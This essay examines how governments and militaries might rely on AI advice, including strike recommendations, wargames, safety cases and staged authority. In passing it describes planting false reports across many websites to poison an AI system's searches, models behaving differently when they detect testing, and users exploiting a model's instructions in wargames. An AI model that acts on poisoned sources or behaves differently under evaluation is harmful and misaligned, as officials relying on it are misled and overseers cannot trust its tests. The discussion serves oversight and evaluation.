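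The constitution allows Claude to keep its opinions to itself, but calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". Claude should also offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that a small nudge could shift a whole society. Claude Sonnet 5's reluctance to give verdicts on policy fits that aim, but its record on disclosure fits less well, since it stated its own view in fewer than half of its critical replies.

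The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. An official would probably endorse relying on Claude to find a clause in a treaty, but not losing the ability to tell whether it was the right clause. The test works less well for public decisions, because most of the people affected by a minister's reliance on AI are not the ones who decide whether to endorse it.

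OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, while supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

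OpenAI's Model Spec is meant to avoid both flattery and paternalism. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. The model should point out consequences the user has overlooked and then leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show what the model should do in hard cases, which would include advising on whether to bomb a target.

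Published standards describe how developers intend their models to behave. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and it mentions specialised models that do not fully fit it. A ministry that buys a custom version therefore cannot assume that the published standard describes that version.

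### Three ways to answer "Should we strike?"

Suppose a commander asks an AI system whether to destroy a missile launcher tonight. The system could decline to answer, lay out the considerations, or make a recommendation with stated probabilities.

*Declining* makes most sense when nobody has tested the system on such decisions and it lacks the secret intelligence that matters most. A refusal can't push the commander towards a bad strike, and it leaves no doubt about who is responsible. But the commander still has to decide, perhaps with worse advice, and the refusal may withhold useful information, such as the presence of a school next to the launcher. According to Anthropic's constitution, unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, which seems right here.

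*Laying out the considerations* leaves the choice to the person with the authority to make it, and the commander can check each point separately. It suits questions on which well-informed people disagree about values. But someone has to choose the considerations, and the list can omit one side's best argument. The commander also won't know whether the system would firmly pick a side if forced to. When the evidence is lopsided, giving both sides equal space can mislead by suggesting a close call.

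A *recommendation with probabilities* lets others challenge the system's conclusion and later score parts of it. The probabilities have to refer to events, because no outcome would show a statement like "There is a 70 per cent chance that you should strike" to be right or wrong.

Suppose the system estimates that the launcher has a 30 per cent chance of hitting a city if left alone and a 10 per cent chance if struck, and that the strike has a 15 per cent chance of killing civilians nearby. Let *A* be the harm of a missile hitting the city and *C* the harm of those civilian deaths. Ignoring other consequences, the strike does less expected harm if

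0.20 × *A* > 0.15 × *C*

that is, if *A* is more than three-quarters of *C*. The system can then recommend the strike on the condition that the commander judges a hit on the city to be at least that bad. The forecasts come from the system and the value judgement from a person who answers for it. The main objection is that "10 per cent if struck" is a conditional forecast, which AI systems have been worse at than ordinary ones, and a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement.

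This conditional form seems the best default for a system with a good record on similar forecasts. Without such a record, it is safer to give only the considerations. Declining works best when it is partial, so that the system gives the facts and the law but leaves the commander to judge the value of the lives at stake. If the law is clear, the system should say so plainly, even if the commander would prefer a list of arguments for both sides.

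### Unwelcome advice about a boat

The Pentagon's chatbot gave a similarly plain answer in its first month. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) describes how posters around the building and an email from Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, urged everybody to use GenAI.mil when it opened in December 2025. The user who asked it about killing two survivors clinging to a boat's wreckage posed as a commander who suspected the boat of carrying drugs, and asked whether any of the commander's actions violated department policy.

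According to Futurism, the chatbot replied that several of the actions would clearly violate policy and the laws of armed conflict. Its strongest wording, "unambiguously illegal", described the order to kill the survivors. The ban on attacking shipwrecked people is old and well known, so the answer required little expertise. It is more interesting as evidence of candour, because the secretary had personally promoted the tool and it still called an order illegal without hedging.

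The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the user asked whether the actions broke the rules, and that wording may have prompted a sycophantic model to say yes. A better test would present the same facts twice, once in the words of a commander who firmly believes the second strike is lawful and once in the words of one who fears it is not. If the chatbot told both commanders that the order was illegal, it would have shown candour as well as knowledge of the law.

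### Developers, governments and planted falsehoods

Goldman's advice to examine an expert's interests applies to everyone who can shape what an AI system says, starting with its developer. The most important legal dispute about that power is *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The department had excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax contract terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ended the dispute, for now, by upholding the exclusion, with one of the three judges dissenting.

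The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A separate dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that Claude would work as intended. The majority rejected the argument that the government was punishing Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, because it concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. But a federal court in California found that related measures against the company were unlawful retaliation.

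Whichever court was right about the law, a developer's control does matter to a military customer, as the appeals court said. But every developer has this control, so replacing Claude with another model only replaces one company's choices with another's. Users notice when Claude won't do a task, which was the issue in this case, but they would be much less likely to notice a slant in its advice. The ruling may make such a slant more likely, if companies conclude that they will lose contracts when their models displease the customer. This is speculation, but an official can't rule it out by reading a model's answers.

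The organisation that deploys a system can also shape its advice. Fu and colleagues instructed five models in writing to adopt a political persona, and the persona explained between 11 and 25 per cent of the variation in where their comments fell on the left-right scale. Users often can't see such instructions. Anthropic's constitution lets the deploying organisation restrict topics and assign a persona, but not have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. An office that wants support for its policy could still tilt the advice within those limits.

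Besides giving different states different recommendations, models can favour some governments over others. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) kept a policy's content the same and changed only which foreign actor supported it. On a security policy, Claude Sonnet reacted most strongly to Chinese and Russian support. Gemini rated policies much lower when certain actors endorsed them, even on an economic question.

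A Western official might not see this as a slant, because it matches what colleagues already think. It can even be reasonable, since Russian support for a ceasefire plan may be a sign that the plan favours Russia. But if the official wants to know whether the plan's terms are good, the system should judge the terms and mention the endorsement separately. The same goes for models that lean the other way, such as those that gave answers more favourable to Russia when asked about Ukraine in certain languages. None of these results shows that a government ordered the slant, since a model can absorb one from its training text.

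A hostile state could plant false material for AI systems to absorb, either in text that developers may later collect for training or on pages that a system will find when it searches for an answer. Suppose the state puts a false report of a border massacre on 200 websites. A system that searches for the event will find what look like 200 confirmations, although they all come from one author and should count as no more than one. Obscure events are probably the easiest targets, because few accurate reports compete with the false ones.

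Both companies' standards address part of the problem. OpenAI's revised list of risks includes manipulation by third parties, according to Mowshowitz. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be sceptical of unreliable websites and treat instructions in a document as information, not as commands. That should help against a planted instruction to recommend a ceasefire, but a planted lie about a massacre contains no instruction to ignore. Tests for sycophancy would not detect such a lie either, because a deceived system gives every user the same false answer.

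### What inside access can establish

Outsiders can find some of these faults by comparing answers, but they cannot learn a model's own side this way if it always follows the user. Ministral almost always did so on policy questions, so Pradhan and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple statistical test applied to the numbers inside a model as it processes a request. The probe identified Ministral's own side with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53 per cent. When the researchers altered those numbers, the advice reversed in two of the three models they could examine this way, so the hidden position can affect what the user reads.

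They could do this only with the three models whose developers publish the internal numbers. For GPT, Grok and Claude, they had to rely on the answers. Outside evaluators who work inside a company with full access could run the same experiments on its closed models. They could also check facts that outsiders cannot establish by prompting the model: whether the training data rewarded agreement, whether the developer gave the model political instructions, and whether the version sold to a ministry is the one that passed the tests.

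Even with full access, evaluators find only the positions they think to probe for, and a model with no slant on student debt may have one on Taiwan. A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access may not be free to publish everything they find, so a ministry needs to know what they examined and what the developer could remove from their report.

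## What should an institution require before it acts on AI advice?

Test scores and evaluators' reports help a ministry only if it has decided what they need to show. Engineers decide this by writing a *safety case* before they operate dangerous equipment. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for one stated use, supported by evidence that others can inspect. Britain made oil companies write safety cases for their offshore platforms after 167 people died in the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988.

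### Wargames that may not count

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame using a language model should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. The argument concerns *open-ended* games, in which players can attempt anything they can describe and a referee, or *adjudicator*, decides what happens. If a language model both plays Russia and adjudicates, its output determines what Russia attempts and whether the attempt works.

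An institution can think highly of AI and still make this demand. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) held that AI systems were rapidly approaching expert level in strategic planning and would one day surpass it. But they also reviewed 100 studies and warned that an AI referee in a wargame can introduce bias, inconsistency or needless escalation. The danger grows when AI also plays a side, because fewer people oversee the game.

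The 2026 paper names five failure modes. The table shows how each might look in a game about blockading a port and lists a check that could expose it.

| Failure mode | Possible example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Staff who already want a blockade reword the briefing until the blockade works, then present this as the game's finding | Keep a log of every run, including abandoned ones |
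| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that the blockade collapses in week three, and nobody can find out why | Have human referees rule on the same moves |
| Role collapse | The model playing the enemy turns into a helpful assistant and goes along with the planners | Mix its moves with moves by human experts and have others grade them blind |
| Escalation through adjudication | Both sides are cautious, but the referee keeps inventing collisions and misfires | Replay the same moves under several referees |
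| Failure of strategic imagination | Nobody proposes letting a neutral state inspect the cargo | Compare the moves with a list that diplomats wrote beforehand |

Some of this has already happened in milder forms. In Payne's nuclear games, for example, the software that simulated accidents caused two of the three all-out attacks. Matlin and colleagues also warned that users can exploit a model's instructions to get the outcome they want, and that training a model to be helpful can make it worse at playing an adversary.

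Taken literally, the 2026 proposal is too broad. A planner who hears an odd idea in an AI-run game and then confirms it with a naval engineer is relying on the engineer. A better rule would require stronger evidence the more a decision depends on the game itself.

### A safety case for one exercise

In the Arctic game that Wolfe describes, ChatGPT plays Russia. A NATO staff could realistically use a system this way to find weak points in its plan for a confrontation near Svalbard. The safety case for this use could start from the claim that planners may use this version of the system to suggest Russian moves that could make the plan fail, but not to estimate how likely Russia is to make them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates such constrained claims, which hold only within limits, from plain assertions that a system is safe.

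Smaller claims support the main one. Each needs evidence and a list of *defeaters*, which are facts that would undo it.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The system finds most of the important moves | Russia specialists first list 40 moves, and the system finds at least 32 of them | The missing eight include the most dangerous ones |
| The moves are possible | A lawyer and a naval officer check every move that changes the plan | The checkers pass a plausible invention |
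| The moves do not depend on wording | The staff repeat the game with reworded and translated briefings | A whole type of move disappears when one sentence changes |
| People decide the outcomes | Human referees record their reasons | The referees mostly copy what the system proposes |
| Nobody treats the game as a forecast | An auditor reads the planning papers that follow | A briefing cites the game as evidence of what Russia will do |

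The first check could have exposed the lack of nuclear threats in the Arctic game, and the second the invented "Scientific Safety Zone".

A safety case also contains *warrants*, which state what each step of the argument depends on. For example, finding 32 of the 40 moves on the specialists' list is good evidence only if the list is good. If the specialists all overlooked the same Russian option, the system could score 40 out of 40 and still miss it.

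The staff could realistically complete this case, because a bad suggestion would waste only an afternoon and a good one can be checked before anyone changes the plan. They could not complete one for the claim that the plan will deter Russia. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

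An institution can also use an incomplete case to decide whether to continue a project. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case is meant to show that RobotCorp could make a sound case for deploying the agent safely once it has added certain controls and gathered certain evidence. That is enough to decide whether to fund this work, but it is not an argument that the agent is safe to deploy now.

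Safety cases can be worthless, though. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A language model can now write a persuasive safety case in minutes, so an auditor has to inspect the evidence behind it, and the institution should pay somebody to look for reasons its claims might be wrong.

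### Does human advice meet this standard?

An institution that requires proof of competence only from AI may reject an AI that would advise it better than its human advisers do. Ministers do not ask generals for a safety case, yet human advisers can be badly overconfident, like the security officials Friedman studied. Wargames run by people can also lack transparency. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* calls modern games run by and for the US government expensive, opaque and prone to hyperbole.

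*Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, from the newsletter fp21, is wary of using AI for any task where the user can't personally validate the answer. As a strict rule, this would also exclude most human experts, since a foreign minister can't validate a nuclear physicist's answer either. The institution can check the adviser for the minister by testing it on other questions.

There is still good reason to ask more of AI systems, because one system can advise a whole government. Suppose 100 embassies each ask their own analyst the same question, and each analyst independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. About ten embassies will get bad advice, and the other 90 can correct them. If all 100 instead ask one system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the average number of embassies with bad advice falls to five. But on one question in 20, all 100 are wrong and none can correct the others.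 An enemy who can get a copy of the system can search for those questions in advance.

An institution should not reject an imperfect system when the people it would assist are worse, but outperforming them is not enough. The safety case should compare decisions made with the system to decisions made without it, and separately show that the institution could survive the system being wrong everywhere at once. It obviously could if the system only drafted cables, but for warning of an attack it would need a second source of warning that does not use the same system.

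### The rules for human analysts

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations, and explain any change from earlier assessments. Directive 206 requires them to cite their sources.

Directive 203 also sets probability ranges for terms of likelihood. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Analysts must distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the assessment, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst might think an attack unlikely but have low confidence in that view because it is based on a single intercept.

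Under these rules, the false report about the Chinese ship would have had to trace the nuclear claim to a particular intercept or document and distinguish what that source stated from what the chatbot inferred. Anyone rewriting the report would also have had to keep the uncertainty of a "might", using a word with a defined probability. The rules existed and the report still circulated, so an institution needs someone to enforce them before an AI-assisted report leaves the office.

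Enforcing the format is not enough, because a language model can easily learn to write "very likely" in the right places. But the numbers attached to these terms allow an institution to test how the system uses them. The institution can collect every past claim that the system called "very likely" and count how many proved true. If only 60 per cent did, the system is using the analysts' vocabulary without meeting their standard. The same test would be just as useful for the analysts' own claims.

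### Testing rules that miss military advice

A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the staff who operate them. The memorandum exempts national security systems, so its rules mostly don't cover advice on war.

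The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but this does not cover a chatbot that recommends a strike to a commander, because the chatbot is not a weapon. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Britain's rules for AI in defence, published in 2024 as JSP 936, do cover the armed forces and make senior officers responsible for the use of AI.

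Nuclear weapons have stricter rules. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. But AI is entering the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of nuclear command, according to the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. A president could therefore make the decision personally, as the law intends, but base it on a warning that an AI system had assessed.

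The practitioners in that survey agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Developers can't make up for this, because they often don't know how customers are using their systems. Defense One (2026) reported that one Anthropic official's chief worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling targeting lists. Anthropic officials learned only afterwards that the military had used their tools to plan a 3 January operation.

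Perry (2026), an officer, proposes a test in *Trust but Verify* that commanders could apply themselves. It treats language models like junior lieutenants and scores them on character, competence and control, meaning whether people can still override, audit and understand them. Perry combines existing test results into a weighted total and calls for better measures of transparency and accountability. The three criteria are sensible, but a weighted total can hide a disqualifying weakness. If competence counts for half, a brilliant model that nobody can override could outscore a good model that people can override. In a safety case, a failure on control would stop deployment however well the model did on character and competence.

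Military benchmarks could supply some of the evidence. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests models on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and finds critical gaps. A model that fails should not advise on targets, but passing is not enough, because the model may still recommend a lawful attack that starts an unnecessary war.

### The Pentagon's hurry

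Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, aims to give the military the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. Hegseth considers moving too slowly a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", or AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

Hegseth has a point about delay. A rule that takes a year to approve a model would leave staff with systems several generations old, which make more mistakes. But *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lowering safety thresholds to adopt AI faster may itself put the United States at a disadvantage against China, because adversaries can exploit unreliable systems.

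An institution can meet the 30-day target and still test a model seriously if it prepares the test before the model arrives. A computer can run and mark several hundred factual questions overnight, but experts take much longer to grade strategic recommendations blind. The Pentagon could therefore release a new model for drafting and document searches within days, and keep using the previous one for advice on using force until the experts have finished. NATO's Maven Smart System, which supports military decisions, reached full operational capability in August 2026 after extensive testing across NATO's operational command, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Outsiders would still want to know how often the system's advice was right.

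### Earning authority on acne

An institution can also let a system earn authority in stages. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A doctor checks its work less closely as its record grows:

| Stage | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each decision afterwards |
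| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the harm a bad choice can do. Decisions are frequent and similar, and a doctor can usually correct a wrong one. By the time the checks loosen, the state has hundreds of past decisions like the ones the system will make next.

The weekly sample is meant to detect whether the system gets worse. If 2 per cent of prescriptions became faulty and the doctor sampled 20 a week, the chance of sampling at least one faulty prescription would be about a third in one week and about 80 per cent over four weeks. Four weeks of slightly worse acne treatment is tolerable. The state should also decide in advance what would send the system back to the first stage, such as a serious error or a new version.

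A cargo-screening system could follow the same path because customs officers inspect thousands of ships, but decisions about whether to board a foreign ship at the risk of war are too rare for that. If a navy faced four such decisions a year, it would take 25 years to complete the first stage and 125 to reach the 500th case. By then the developer would have replaced the model many times, and the navy's rivals would have changed too. Reviewing decisions afterwards is also much less useful when a mistake has already started a war.

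An official should keep approving each rare decision in advance, however long the system's record. The navy can still gradually reduce its checks on the routine work behind these decisions, such as matching ship names and translating manifests, as the system's record on those tasks grows. Past crises and exercises can add some evidence about the system's final recommendations, but they can't replace a few hundred real decisions with known results.

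### Who answers for the decision?

Even if a system were shown to be competent at such decisions, people might have reasons to keep making them, including accountability. Perry asks who takes responsibility if a language model's recommendation leads to strategic failure. Voters can remove a minister and a court martial can punish an officer, but neither can hold a model to account. The obvious answer is to hold the person who acted on the advice responsible.

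Holding a person responsible for a decision made on AI advice is fair only if they had a real chance to decide differently. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that using AI agents to combine data, analyse intelligence and manage battles may make it impossible to retain human judgement, because the agents take over initiative and interpretation. An officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds with an AI summary takes the blame without having had much control over the decision. Institutions should therefore give the responsible person the underlying evidence, enough time to examine it, and the power to refuse without damaging their career.

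The second reason is that people disagree about values. A system may predict the consequences of defending an ally better than any minister and still have no special claim to decide how much risk of war a country's citizens should run for that ally's independence. People would have to agree on what makes an answer to that question better before they could say that the system judges it better.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He argues that political authority needs a justification all reasonable citizens could accept, and that they will reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Published test results weaken this objection on some questions. If a system has publicly forecast floods better than officials 5,000 times, it is hard to reasonably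 dispute that it is better at forecasting them. The objection still applies to contested aims, because there are no test results to publish for those.

*The Threat of Algocracy* (John Danaher, 2016) argues that citizens need to be able to participate in and understand public decisions, and that opaque algorithms threaten this even when they produce good results. For example, parliament cannot debate the case for war if the minister can say only that the system recommended it.

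### The price of refusing better advice

The strongest reply to all three arguments is that people may die if institutions follow them. Suppose a system that decides when to evacuate towns threatened by missiles or floods would save 40 more people a year than the officials who decide now. Keeping the officials in charge protects everyone's right to have decisions made by people they can vote out, but 40 more people die each year, and many of them would presumably have preferred that the system decide.

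On evacuations this reply seems right, since nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better and the system's record can show whether it achieves this. But handing such decisions to the system need not bypass democracy. A parliament can authorise it by law, limit it to evacuations, publish its record and withdraw the authority later. Elected governments have already chosen to equip warships with guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor could not react in time.

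The reply is weaker for decisions about whether to go to war. No system has a record on such decisions that could show how many lives it would save. People also disagree about how many lives are worth risking for an ally, and counting deaths can't settle that. A government can get most of the benefit by taking the system's forecasts seriously while making the decision itself. Keeping the decision leads to more deaths only when ministers ignore good advice.

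Ministers should also have to account for overruling AI advice. An official who overrules a system with a proven record could write down why before the outcome is known, and an auditor could later count how often the overrides were right. If most of a minister's overrides on flood warnings were wrong, parliament could ask why the minister keeps making them, or change the law so that the warnings go out even if the minister objects.
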